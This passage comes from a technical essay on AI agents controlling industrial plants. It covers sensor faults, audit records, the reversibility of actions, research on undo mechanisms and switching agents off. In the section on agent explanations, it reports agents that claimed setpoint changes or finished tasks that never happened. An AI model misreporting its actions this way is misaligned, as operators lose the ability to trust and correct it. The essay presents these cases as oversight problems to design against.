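A false level reading had far worse consequences at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, a tower there overfilled, and liquid from it then overfilled a drum and shot out of the stack like a geyser, according to CSB (2025), a digest by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The explosions and fires that followed killed 15 people and injured 180, as stated in CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

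The liquid in the tower normally stood 6½ feet high, but shortly before the accident it had reached 158 feet without the operators knowing, according to investigation findings reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. Technicians had calibrated the level transmitter with a setting from outdated data sheets, which had probably not changed since 1975. The false readings and poor communication influenced an operator's decision to keep the tower's drain valve closed.

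The alarms did not make up for the bad reading. According to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast*, BP's investigators assumed in their interim report that the tower's redundant high- and low-level alarms had not worked.

No AI agent took part, but one in the operator's place would have received the same reading. A gate that compared this reading with a limit would not have refused more feed, and allowing for a few percentage points of sensor error would not have helped, because the error was much larger. Comparing the amounts of liquid entering and leaving the tower should have exposed the error, because liquid that goes in and does not come out must collect somewhere.

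The CSB traced the bad reading to the way the refinery was run. As Oil & Gas Journal reports, the agency cited a lack of effective preventive maintenance and of reviews before changes and start-ups. The refinery had investigated only three of eight known earlier releases from the same unit's blowdown system. An agent added to equipment in this condition would rely on neglected sensors.

### The drifting sensor in the timber dryer

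The Swedish research institute RISE tested whether AI agents would notice a failing sensor in a simulated sawmill, according to the trade publication Elektroniktidningen. The agents monitored a timber dryer, diagnosed faults and requested actions within set limits. A moisture sensor then gradually began to show wrong values. None of the models RISE tested identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged despite the limits on the agents' requests.

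Elektroniktidningen does not name the models or give the number of runs, so the result does not show how often a current model would miss such a fault. The magazine also does not say whether the agents had a second measurement to compare with the sensor. If they had only the drifting values, they may have faced the same problem as the tank's gate, which no model could have solved. If they also had, for example, the weight of the timber, which falls as water leaves it, they overlooked available evidence. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, thinks an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see.

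RISE is working on adding context to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it sits, which unit it uses and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50 degrees may be normal in a timber dryer but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. This context helps an agent reject an impossible value or a wrong unit, but it would help less with slow drift, because a drifting sensor can stay within the plausible range for a long time. The work is part of a larger project that Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026) lists as running until April 2029, so more detailed results may follow.

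### Second sensors and mass balances

A second level sensor reveals a constant error in the tank's level reading. If one sensor shows 67.5% and the other 72.5%, the gate cannot determine which is wrong, but it can use the higher value to protect the upper limit, and would then refuse to hold the inflow at 70 m³/h. With three sensors showing 67.5%, 72.4% and 72.6%, it can use the middle value and report the odd one to the maintenance crew. The plant can then keep running on a reading close to the tank's true level, so engineers pay for a third sensor where false refusals are expensive.

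Extra sensors help only if they fail independently. Three identical transmitters calibrated from the same outdated data sheet would all give the same wrong reading. Sensors that work on different principles, such as a float and a radar gauge, are less likely to share a fault, although a technician can still enter the wrong tank height for both.

A mass balance compares the level with the flows. If meters measure both the inflow and the drain, software can calculate

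$$r=\Delta L-(q-d)\,\Delta t ,$$

the difference between how much the reading changed and how much it should have changed. Suppose both flows are 50 m³/h and the level sensor drifts down by five points in two hours. The reading falls by 2.5 points an hour although the flows are equal, so $r$ is −2.5 points after one hour.

Flow meters also have errors, which limit what the balance can detect. If each meter is accurate to 1%, the two together can be wrong by about 1 m³/h. A drift of 2.5 points an hour is large enough to detect despite this error, but a drift of five points over a week is only 0.03 points an hour, which is too small. Adding up the flows for longer does not help, because an error of 1 m³/h grows to 24 m³ in a day. The balance also gives $r=0$ for a sensor with a constant error. Detecting slow drift or a constant error requires a second sensor or a manual dipstick reading.

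The balance can also replace a missing measurement. If the level sensor stops sending data, the gate can estimate the level by adding the net flow to the last good reading. The uncertainty in this estimate grows by about one point an hour, so the gate has to lower its highest admissible level at the same rate, and after a few hours it should stop admitting increases.

A frozen sensor is more dangerous than a silent one, because software that checks only whether a number has arrived will accept the old value. When the tank gains 20 m³/h, the reading should rise by five points in 15 minutes, so a flat line is a sign of a fault. When the inflow equals the drain, a healthy sensor and a frozen one both give a flat line. To tell them apart, an operator could raise the inflow by 5 m³/h for 15 minutes and check that the reading rises by 1.25 points. An agent could run the same test if its action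 envelope allows it and the tank has room for the liquid.

Some sensors also stop being informative at one end of their range. A transmitter that covers the tank only up to 90% shows 90% for every higher level. The gate should treat that reading as "90% or more" and plan for the most dangerous level in that range.

### The relief valve light at Three Mile Island

A sensor can work perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The standard example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened as it should when the pressure rose, but failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile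 Island (1979), the operators relied on the light, believed that the valve had closed and did not heed other indications.

The same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the plant's owners had the light installed after that incident. The President's Commission found that the light did not show the valve's actual position, so it did not make the valve observable.

Other investigations blamed the accident on operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it also investigated why they were confused. An inquiry into an agent's mistake should do the same. If the agent acted on a signal that didn't measure what it appeared to measure, replacing the model will not fix the cause.

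Software that sends commands to a plant can easily repeat the error, because a successful transmission is simple to record and looks like a result. Reading the value back from the plant gives stronger evidence, but how strong depends on where the value comes from. Take a command that lowers the tank's inflow from 55 to 50 m³/h, which should stop the level from rising:

| Evidence | What it confirms | What can still be wrong |
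|---|---|---|
| The gate has sent the command | The command left the gate | The controller may not have received it |
| The controller returns the value 50 | The controller has the setpoint | The valve may be stuck |
| A position sensor shows movement | The valve responded | The valve may leak |
| A flow meter shows 50 m³/h | Liquid enters at the intended rate | The drain may have clogged |
| The level stops rising | The action had its intended effect | The level sensor may be wrong |

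The safety layer on the Korean test plant reached the second row. The light at Three Mile Island reached only the first.

The evidence further down the table is stronger but takes longer to arrive. The flow meter responds within seconds, while the level takes 12 minutes to become one point lower than it would have been without the command. Software can so use the flow meter to check the valve and the level to check the process, with a separate deadline for each. In a slower plant such as the Korean chamber, the final evidence takes hours to arrive, and until it does, the record should describe the effect as unconfirmed.

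### What a record of an action should hold

The second kind of observability concerns people. An operator who finds the tank unusually full needs to find out whether the agent caused it, what the agent was responding to and whether the gate worked. A useful record answers these questions without anyone having to ask the agent. For one decision on the tank, it might look like this, with a gate that allows for a sensor error of five points:

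| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plant state | 14:00, level reading 61.0%, 20 seconds old; inflow 70 m³/h; drain open; normal operation |
| Proposal | Hold the inflow at 70 m³/h until 14:15 |
| Limits tested | Inflow limit 70 m³/h, margin 0; level limit 80%, forecast peak 78.5% with sensor allowance, margin 1.5 points |
| Verdict | Admitted, with the version of the gate and its limits |
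| Measured result | 14:15, level reading 67.25%; forecast 66.0% |

The age of the reading shows whether the gate used fresh data. The final row shows the same 1.25-point gap that exposed the clogged drain earlier. Without the forecast beside it, 67.25% would look unremarkable.

Logged margins help engineers identify which actions a fault may have affected. Suppose a technician finds that the level sensor had been reading eight points low for three weeks, three more than the gate allowed for. Engineers can search the log for every action admitted in that period with a margin of less than three points on the level limit, because each of these may have taken the tank above 80%. The action in the example is one of them. If the log recorded only "passed", they would have to recalculate every decision. Margins can also show a trend, such as an agent leaving slightly less room each day.

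The log should include refused proposals, since repeated attempts to change something outside the envelope may reveal a misunderstanding or a badly placed limit. It should also record who or what made each change, because if the operator adjusts the same inflow by hand, a single trend line does not show which movements were the agent's.

*Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, an industry group's manifesto, asks for much of this. In it, Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley say engineers should be able to restore the complete state of the plant at the time of a decision, including the active constraints and relevant history. Engineers should also be able to search all agents at once for every decision in which a given constraint was active, and see the alternatives the agent considered. The engineers with the faulty level sensor would need this kind of search. Van Schalkwyk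 works for XMPro, a company in this market, and the document offers arguments but no tests.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently, so restoring the plant's state may not reproduce the model's proposal. The record must therefore contain the original proposal word for word. A gate with fixed rules should produce the same verdict when given the same state, proposal and software version, and engineers can rerun it to check.

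The software outside the agent should write the record, and the agent should not be able to edit it. Some plants must keep such records by law. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partner agencies from six other countries, warns that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce.

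### Why the agent's explanation is weaker evidence

A language model can also explain its action in plain words. In the example above, it might write that it held the inflow at 70 m³/h because the level was below target and the drain was working normally. Operators will find this explanation easier to read than a table of margins, and may be tempted to treat it as the reason for the action.

The explanation, like the proposal, is text that the model generated, not a measurement of the process that produced the proposal. The model may have chosen 70 m³/h because a similar number appeared in an old log, and then written a sensible reason that had no influence on the choice. An operator cannot tell from the text whether the stated reason influenced the choice. CISA lists the difficulty of understanding how an AI model reaches its decisions as a risk for plants, because it makes errors harder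 to diagnose and systems harder to audit.

Explanations can also contain false statements, like the setpoint changes that agents at the Korean plant reported but never made. According to Realtid's Swedish opinion article *AI-agenter får växande mandat utan motsvarande kontroll*, the preprint *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a similar problem in tests of agents with access to e-mail and file systems. Agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. In both cases, people found the error because they had a source of information that did not depend on the agent.

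An agent can explain its action honestly and accurately and still be wrong about the plant if its data are faulty. With the biased sensor, the agent could correctly report that it read 67.5%, applied the rule and expected a peak of 80%. Every step would be sound, but the tank would still reach 85%.

The explanation is still worth keeping as a claim for people to check. If the agent writes that the drain is open when a crew has closed it for cleaning, an operator can catch the mistake before the level changes. Software can check some of these claims automatically. If the agent gives a falling level as its reason, the gate can check whether the level fell. The wording may also show an engineer that the instructions were ambiguous, as they were for the agent that took the distillation column's disturbed composition as its target.

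### A complete log and an operator's attention

Operators can miss information that is on display. Fourteen seconds into the accident at Three Mile Island, an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running. He did not notice two lights showing that valves were closed on both lines, which kept water from reaching the steam generators. Unlike the light for the relief valve, these two showed the true condition of the equipment. A maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why he missed the other, according to the official report as quoted in Physics Today. The operators discovered that the valves were closed and opened them after eight minutes.

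A log takes more effort to check than a light because the operator has to open it. An agent that decides every five minutes produces 288 records a day. If an operator needs two minutes to compare each proposal with the plant's state and the forecast, reviewing one agent's records takes 9.6 hours a day, which is longer than an eight-hour shift. The operator will soon start skimming, and this will seem reasonable because most entries will be fine.

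Software can sort the records and show the operator a few of them. Good candidates are actions with an unusually small margin, results that differ from the forecast, sensors that disagree, and commands that the plant has not confirmed by their deadline. The thresholds need care because CISA warns that false alarms from AI systems distract operators and add to their mental load, which can lead to further human errors. It also warns that operators can come to depend on the AI and miss safety information when the AI misses it. A filter built on the same model as the agent could hide the cases that the agent misjudged, so the selection should rely on measurements and fixed rules as far as possible.

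The operator also has to receive the message in time to act. In the tank with the biased sensor, the true level passes 80% about 25 minutes after the gate admits the proposal. Someone who reads the log at the end of the shift will find an admitted action, a matching forecast and a normal result. A second level sensor, with an alarm that sounds when the two readings differ by more than three points, would alert the operator before the agent made the proposal.

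## What it means for an action to be reversible

An early alarm helps an operator only if there is still time to undo what the agent did. Much advice on industrial agents assumes there is. Atos' *Securing agentic AI in OT and critical infrastructure*, an article from an IT services company, suggests automating "routine, low-impact and reversible actions" within strict boundaries, but does not define "reversible". The word needs a definition because restoring a setting may not undo its effects. If an agent raises the tank's inflow from 50 to 70 m³/h, a few commands bring the inflow back to 50, but the extra liquid is still in the tank.

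### Command, plant state and consequences

Restoring a command is usually easy. Every run on the Korean test plant ended with the original setpoint back in the controller, but the air temperature in the chamber took longer to return. If the temperature follows a simple exponential response with a time constant of three hours, 37% of any change the agent caused would remain three hours after the setpoint was restored, and 5% after nine hours.

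Restoring the plant's state means bringing its levels, temperatures and pressures back to where they were. Even then, some consequences can remain, such as off-specification product, worn parts, emissions or an injured person. If the tank overflowed, a crew could clean up the spill and refill the tank to its old level. Every instrument would show its earlier value, but the spilled liquid would be lost.

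| Action | Restoring the command | Restoring the plant's state | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the tank's inflow | Lower it again in steps | Drain the extra liquid | Lost production upstream |
| Start a standby pump | Stop it | Flow returns to its old value | Wear from one more start |
| Open the acetone plant's blowdown valve | Close it | Pressure builds up again | Hydrogen lost from the process |
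| Let a pump run dry | Restore the liquid supply | Flow may return | A damaged seal |

Software that stores the old setpoint before each change covers only the second column.

### A target, a time and a cost

Whether an action is reversible depends on what counts as being back. Let $G$ be a target set of acceptable plant states, $T$ the time allowed and $C$ the cost allowed. An action is reversible with respect to these if, starting from the state it produced, some sequence of permitted commands satisfies

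$$x(t_n)\in G,\qquad t_n\le T,\qquad \text{total cost}\le C,\qquad x(t)\in X\ \text{ for } 0\le t\le t_n .$$

The plant must be restored by time $t_n$ and must stay within its operating limits $X$ until then. Without that second condition, a tank that overflowed and was then refilled would count as restored.

A set of acceptable states is a more useful target for reversal than the exact earlier state, which may have been a bad one. For example, a tank at 67.5% with an inflow of 70 m³/h is filling by 20 percentage points an hour, and restoring that state would start it filling again. A sensible target is a level of at most 67.5% with the inflow at 50 m³/h, which keeps the level steady. If the tank must not run dry, the target also needs a lower bound on the level.

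The plant must also be able to stay in the target. Vyas and colleagues judge a simulated action partly by how long the plant takes to reach a safe state and whether the recovery lasts, and they name slow recovery as a typical failure of setpoint changes. Placing $G$ inside the safe set ensures that the recovery lasts, provided the model is right.

### How long the tank takes to recover

Suppose the level is 67.5%, the inflow is 70 m³/h and the gate has just admitted another 15 minutes at that rate. The operators then decide that they want the level to stay at 67.5%. The agent can change the inflow by only 5 m³/h every 15 minutes, and 40 m³/h is the lowest value it may use:

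| Time (min) | Inflow (m³/h) | Change in level (points) | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 70 | +5.00 | 72.50% |
| 15–30 | 65 | +3.75 | 76.25% |
| 30–45 | 60 | +2.50 | 78.75% |
| 45–60 | 55 | +1.25 | 80.00% |
| 60–75 | 50 | 0 | 80.00% |
| 75–90 | 45 | −1.25 | 78.75% |
| 90–150 | 40 | −10.00 | 68.75% |
| 150–165 | 45 | −1.25 | 67.50% |

Returning the inflow to 50 m³/h takes an hour, and by then the level is at its operating limit. Lowering the level takes another 1.5 hours at reduced inflow:

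$$5\times 0.25+10\times 1+5\times 0.25=12.5\ \text{points}.$$

The agent also has to wait 15 minutes at 50 m³/h before it may go lower, so the whole recovery takes two hours and 45 minutes. The action is therefore irreversible if $T$ is two hours but reversible if $T$ is three hours, provided the upstream unit can send 12.5 m³ less during the recovery. Restoring the exact starting state, with the inflow back at 70 m³/h, would take four and a half hours, because the agent would first have to drain the tank to 60% to make room for the climb.

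The result also depends on who undoes the action. An operator who is allowed to close the inlet completely could drain 12.5 points in 15 minutes. An agent can reverse the action only slowly, and it could lose even that ability if engineers limited its total change in flow without planning for recovery. Going from 70 down to 40 m³/h and back up to 50 uses 40 m³/h of that allowance. If the agent had only 30 left, it would be stuck at 40 m³/h, and the tank would run empty in under eight hours unless someone stepped in. A gate therefore has to reserve part of the allowance for the return.

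If a partly clogged drain removes 45 m³/h instead of 50, the level peaks at 86.25%, as calculated earlier, and then falls by only 5 points an hour at the lowest permitted inflow. Getting back to 67.5% takes five and a quarter hours, nearly twice as long as with a clear drain. Because the tank is above its limit for part of that time, the action is irreversible under the definition, however long the operators are willing to wait.

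### Comparing the recovery with the process safety time

The process safety time sets a deadline for some of this work. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. If the tank's inflow stays at 70 m³/h from a level of 67.5%, liquid reaches the rim after

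$$\frac{100-67.5}{70-50}=1.625\ \text{hours},$$

or 97.5 minutes. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade magazine, divides this period at the trip point. The tank takes 82.5 minutes to reach the trip at 95%, which leaves 15 minutes for the safety instrumented system to respond. An agent should plan its recovery within the 82.5 minutes, since the rest belongs to the trip.

Only the first part of the recovery, stopping the rise in level, has to meet this deadline, and it takes an hour at the permitted rates. The slow drainage afterwards can take several hours without endangering anyone. This hour begins only when somebody starts the recovery. If the agent or the operator needs half an hour to notice the mistake, the level will already be at 77.5%, and it will still rise to 85% even if they back off immediately.

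The time available to respond depends on how the tank fails. If the drain blocks completely at 67.5%, an inflow of 70 m³/h raises the level to the trip point in less than 24 minutes and to the rim about four minutes later. Even if the agent starts reducing the inflow immediately, it delays the trip by less than three minutes. An engineer who labels an inflow change "reversible" based on normal operation will be wrong in this case.

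Specialists disagree about where the process safety time ends. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 that ends the period when protective action must be complete, which can be before the hazardous event. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee for IEC 61511, the related process-industry standard, calls the concept confusing and often misused, and says the committee had to create a new term. The choice of endpoint makes little difference for the tank, because closing the inlet stops the rise immediately. It matters more in a process that heats itself, where it can become too late to act long before anything breaks.

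### A runaway reaction and a furnace that freezes

Consider a reactor in which the heat produced doubles with every 10 °C, as long as there is enough reactant. Its cooling jacket removes 10 kW for each degree by which the reactor is hotter than the coolant. These are invented figures for a simple model, with the coolant at 120 °C:

| Reactor temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|
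| 130 °C | 100 kW | 100 kW |
| 135 °C | 141 kW | 150 kW |
| 140 °C | 200 kW | 200 kW |
| 145 °C | 283 kW | 250 kW |
| 150 °C | 400 kW | 300 kW |

The reactor normally runs at 130 °C. An agent raises the coolant temperature setpoint from 120 °C to speed up the reaction, then restores it. If the reactor has reached 135 °C by then, it cools back to 130 °C by itself. If it has reached 145 °C, it keeps heating up even though the setpoint is back at 120 °C.

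A stronger action may still work at 145 °C, where coolant at 100 °C would remove 450 kW from the reactor, more than the reaction produces. At 155 °C, the same coolant would remove 550 kW while the reaction produces 566 kW, so it could no longer undo the action, even though the vessel might withstand much higher temperatures. An engineer setting the agent's limits needs to know these temperatures for the real reactor and the delay before colder coolant takes effect.

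Cooling can also become hard to reverse. Suppose an agent switches off a furnace's heater while electricity is expensive. The metal inside is 100 °C above its melting point and loses 20 °C an hour. For the first five hours, switching the heater back on restores the furnace. Once the metal has begun to solidify, the heater must melt it again, and a solid plug may block the outlet in the meantime. How easily the command can be reversed depends on how long the heater has been off, so a fixed label of "reversible" in a list of commands would be misleading.

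### Compensating actions

When an agent cannot return a process to its exact earlier state, it may still reach an acceptable result with a compensating action, which offsets the effects of an earlier action without restoring the earlier state. Suppose a recipe calls for 30 m³ each of two liquids in a vessel the size of the tank, but an agent adds 36 m³ of the first. It cannot remove the extra 6 m³ once the liquids have mixed, but it can add 36 m³ of the second liquid. This restores the proportions and fills the vessel to 72% instead of 60%.

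This stops working if the first mistake is bigger. If 42 m³ of the first liquid has been added, a correct mixture would fill the vessel to 84%, above the 80% limit. Compensation also fails if the wrong mixture has already reacted into something else. The batch is then spoiled and can only be reprocessed, sold at a lower grade or thrown away.

Database researchers developed a similar idea for software in 1987. They divided a long transaction, called a "saga", into smaller steps and paired each step with another that would compensate for it if a later step failed. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents and sorts their actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions can be followed by another action that leaves the world in an acceptable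 state, and irreversible actions allow neither.

Zhai and colleagues argue that once a conflicting action has happened, a better planner cannot avoid the burden of compensating for it. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means that engineers who want more reversible actions have to change the plant or the order of the work, because a more capable model can only use the ways of undoing an action that already exist. They could, for example, add a return line or delay the step that mixes the ingredients.

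The classification assigns a class to each action, but in a plant the class also depends on the plant's state. Holding the tank's inflow at 70 m³/h for 15 minutes is reversible within the limits if the level starts at 67.5%, but if it starts at 70%, the tank will exceed 80% whatever the agent does next.

### Wear, safe shutdowns and doing nothing

Some damage accumulates even when the plant returns to its earlier operating conditions. Metal expands when it heats up, and repeated heating and cooling can grow cracks, which is called thermal fatigue. If a part can take 10,000 temperature cycles of a certain size, it lasts about 14 months when an agent causes one cycle every hour, compared with 27 years at one a day. The temperature record shows a complete recovery after every cycle, so the definition of reversibility has to include the cost of wear. If the part costs $500,000 to replace, each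 cycle costs about $50, which may be more than the value of the energy it saves.

A protective shutdown, by contrast, is safe but expensive to reverse. In the acetone simulation, the restart makes up most of the assumed cost of a stop, and even the milder interlock stays latched for a while after the pressure drops back below its threshold. A rule that allowed an agent only cheap, reversible actions would forbid it from requesting a shutdown even when that was the best action.

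Doing nothing can also remove options. At a level of 72.5% and an inflow of 70 m³/h, the tank is at the edge of its safe set, and an agent that waits another 15 minutes can no longer keep the level within its limit. netzero2050's *Process Safety Management Definitions* gives a related example, a reaction with a safe range of 125 to 150 °C. If the temperature is outside that range, someone has to act, though there may be plenty of time. An agent that waits for better information therefore needs to know how long its current options will last.

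### How machine learning has measured reversibility

Machine-learning researchers came to reversibility by studying exploration. A reinforcement-learning agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and most early theory assumed that it could always recover from a bad one. This assumption is called ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy eventually reaches any other state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break long before the agent had finished exploring. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover from a crash by itself.

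They proposed to limit the agent to policies from which it can return. If someone recalls the agent at time $T$, when the system is in state $S_T$, there must be a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{the system reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r\big)\ge\delta .$$

Here $s_0$ is a home state, such as the helicopter standing on the ground, and $\delta$ is a chosen safety level. The probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the system behaves. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, and tested it on grid worlds and a simulated exploration of Martian terrain.

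One of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples applies well to a plant. An agent knows that a way back exists but not which of two routes is correct. They call the trip unsafe because a single return policy has to work under the agent's actual uncertainty. For the tank, this means finding one back-off that works at every plausible drain rate, rather than a different one for each.

Requiring that a system be able to return to an earlier state does not limit the time or cost of the return. If engineers described a tank only by its level and inflow, an overflow followed by a refill would count as a return to the original state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reduced the computation needed for similar guarantees by starting from states known to be safe and expanding cautiously. A commissioning team widens an operating range in a similar way, but this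 method does not determine which consequences the state description should include.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a price to pay instead of a prohibition. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, so a ban on irreversible changes would stop it from doing its job. Their penalty compares the present state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, the state that would exist if the agent had done something else:

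$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

$R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can reach state $s$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and $\gamma^N$ if it needs $N$ steps, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, so breaking a hundred vases brings a larger penalty than breaking one.

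The choice of baseline affected how the agents behaved. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, some agents took a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. On a plant, such an agent might try to stop operators from discharging a finished batch. When the baseline was the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break, as it would have without them. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems in the small grid worlds they tested.

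Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a plant already heading for trouble. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash at almost any moment. The agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The tank at 70 m³/h has the same problem here as it did with the gate that compared each proposal with no action.

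The penalty also rises gradually with the time needed to undo a change. With $\gamma=0.99$ per 15-minute decision, the 11 decisions needed to bring the tank back give a reachability of $0.99^{11}\approx 0.90$. This value does not show whether the tank met its deadline. The basic formula also does not distinguish between losing a cheap gauge and losing a reactor's lining, though Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value more.

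### Learning reversibility from records

Both of these methods need to know or learn which states can be reached from which others. Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues tried a simpler approach in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), training a neural network to put pairs of events from an agent's experience into chronological order. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a falling glass. The intact glass always comes before the broken one, so the network can order the two with confidence, which suggests that the change is irreversible. A rubber ball bounces back up, so its positions occur in either order and the network can do no better than chance.

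The agent can use this estimate to penalise irreversible actions or to filter them out. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, even an agent that acted at random kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps once the filter had a suitable threshold. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there, a penalty suited the task better because about half of the levels require at least one irreversible move, which a strict filter would block.

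Plant records could cause such a network to mistake reversible changes for irreversible ones, or irreversible changes for reversible ones. During a start-up, a furnace is always cold before it is hot, so a network trained on start-ups might classify heating as irreversible. A shutdown months later reverses the heating, but the network compares only events within a fixed time window, so it would never compare the shutdown with the start-up. Thermal fatigue could cause the opposite error, because the temperature rises and falls in any order and looks fully reversible, while the resulting crack does not appear in the data. Records of a well-run plant also contain few of the accidents that are most important for the network to detect.

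Later work pursues the same aim with different methods. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned classifier to detect when the agent has probably reached a state it can't leave by itself and needs a person. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaces the neural network with a count of how often the agent gets back to a state within $K$ steps of leaving it. Returning the tank to exactly 67.5% with an inflow of 70 m³/h takes 18 decisions, so this method would label the same action irreversible with $K=12$ and reversible with $K=20$.

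Sorstkins and colleagues also let the agent undo bad moves. In a grid world with a cliff, this reduced falls off the cliff by more than 99.8%, and their tests attributed most of the benefit to the undo operation. But the operation resets the simulation to its previous state, which can't be done in a real plant. The result supports undoing mistakes during training in a simulator, but it is little evidence of how an agent would recover a real reactor. Research on learning without resets continues, for instance with the benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026).

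### Undo for software agents

Undoing actions is also a problem, though a milder one, for agents that book flights or change databases, and some of their undo mechanisms are useful in industrial control. These mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It also warns that this count mixes restoring an agent's memory with compensating for an unfinished task and with undoing an effect in the outside world. The difference matters in a plant because restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state does not return a tank to its earlier level.

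In their own simulated tests, Zhai and colleagues let users change their minds while an agent was working. Their method undid only the work from the first conflicting action onwards. The results were as good as those from starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. Part of that gain depends on the environment staying the same while the agent undoes its work. In a plant, a tank may keep filling during that time, so a correct list of inverse commands can be out of date by the time the agent sends it.

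*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action can be reversed before the agent takes it. People write down in advance which tool calls can reverse or compensate for which others, and how much is lost each time. When an agent proposes a call, the software searches for a sequence of calls that would undo it and scores that sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. The version tested blocked calls whose undo sequence scored below 0.80. Average task scores rose in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task area. Four of six models improved at airline bookings, but the two strongest got worse. The paper does not establish why, and one cannot tell from the scores whether the gains came from the search for an inverse or simply from blocking more calls.

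Kang and colleagues stress that the sequence is a hypothesis about recovery, not proof of it. Their software checks the sequence against the current state but does not simulate the state after the action. That would be a serious gap on the tank. If the agent raises the inflow from 65 to 70 m³/h when the level is 74%, the obvious inverse is to lower it to 65 again. But the agent has to wait 15 minutes before it may do so, and even the fastest back-off then lets the level peak at 86.5%. A plant could keep the searchable list of inverses and add a simulation of the recovery.

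A different kind of failure occurs when a command takes effect but the reply never arrives. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with two small open-weight models, which completed 83.5% of the trials when nothing went wrong. Among those same trials, they succeeded in only 46.7% when the reply was lost. With a simple rule to retry after an error, 53.3% of trials ended with a duplicate effect, such as a second payment.

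Attaching a unique key to each command lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. On the three workflows whose receiving system supported such keys, recovery was complete and there were no duplicates. On the other workflows the keys often made no difference, and across all 12 the advantage over simple retries was not statistically established. A private log of the agent's commands barely helped, because the agent could not tell from it whether the last command had taken effect.

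Commands to a plant should be harmless if repeated. Suppose an agent asks to raise the tank's inflow by 10%, from 50 to 55 m³/h. An accidental repeat of that request would raise it to 60.5 m³/h unless a step limit blocked it. A command to set the inflow to 55 m³/h has the same result however often it arrives. The command still needs an expiry time, because a late repeat could overwrite a lower value that an operator has set since.

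Operators also need to see which effects an undo function will not reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through graphical interfaces, previews the steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for. A similar screen for the tank could show that the inflow will be back at 50 m³/h in an hour, but that the level will peak at 80% and not return to 67.5% until 16:45 if the recovery starts at 14:00.

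Such a forecast is harder when several agents share a plant. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the open problems of rollback, because undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. For example, one agent might raise the tank's inflow from 50 to 55 m³/h, and another might open the drain to 55 m³/h to keep the level steady. If the first agent then undoes only its own change, the inflow returns to 50 m³/h while the drain stays at 55 m³/h, and the tank starts to lose 5 points an hour.

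## Stopping the agent and handing control back

An operator who notices an agent making a mistake will probably want to switch it off. When an agent in office software stops while editing files, the files usually stay as they are, but a plant keeps running on the last commands it received. Suppose the tank is at 60% and the agent has raised the inflow to 70 m³/h to refill it, planning to reduce the flow later. If the operator stops the agent now, nobody sends the later commands, so the flow controller keeps the inflow at 70 m³/h and the tank trips an hour and 45 minutes later.

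If the inlet valve instead closes when it loses its signal, the tank runs empty in 72 minutes. Either way, switching the agent off sets the inflow, so engineers should test it like any other action on the plant. The fallback is the control arrangement that takes over when an agent is rejected, fails or is switched off.

### Detecting an agent that has stopped

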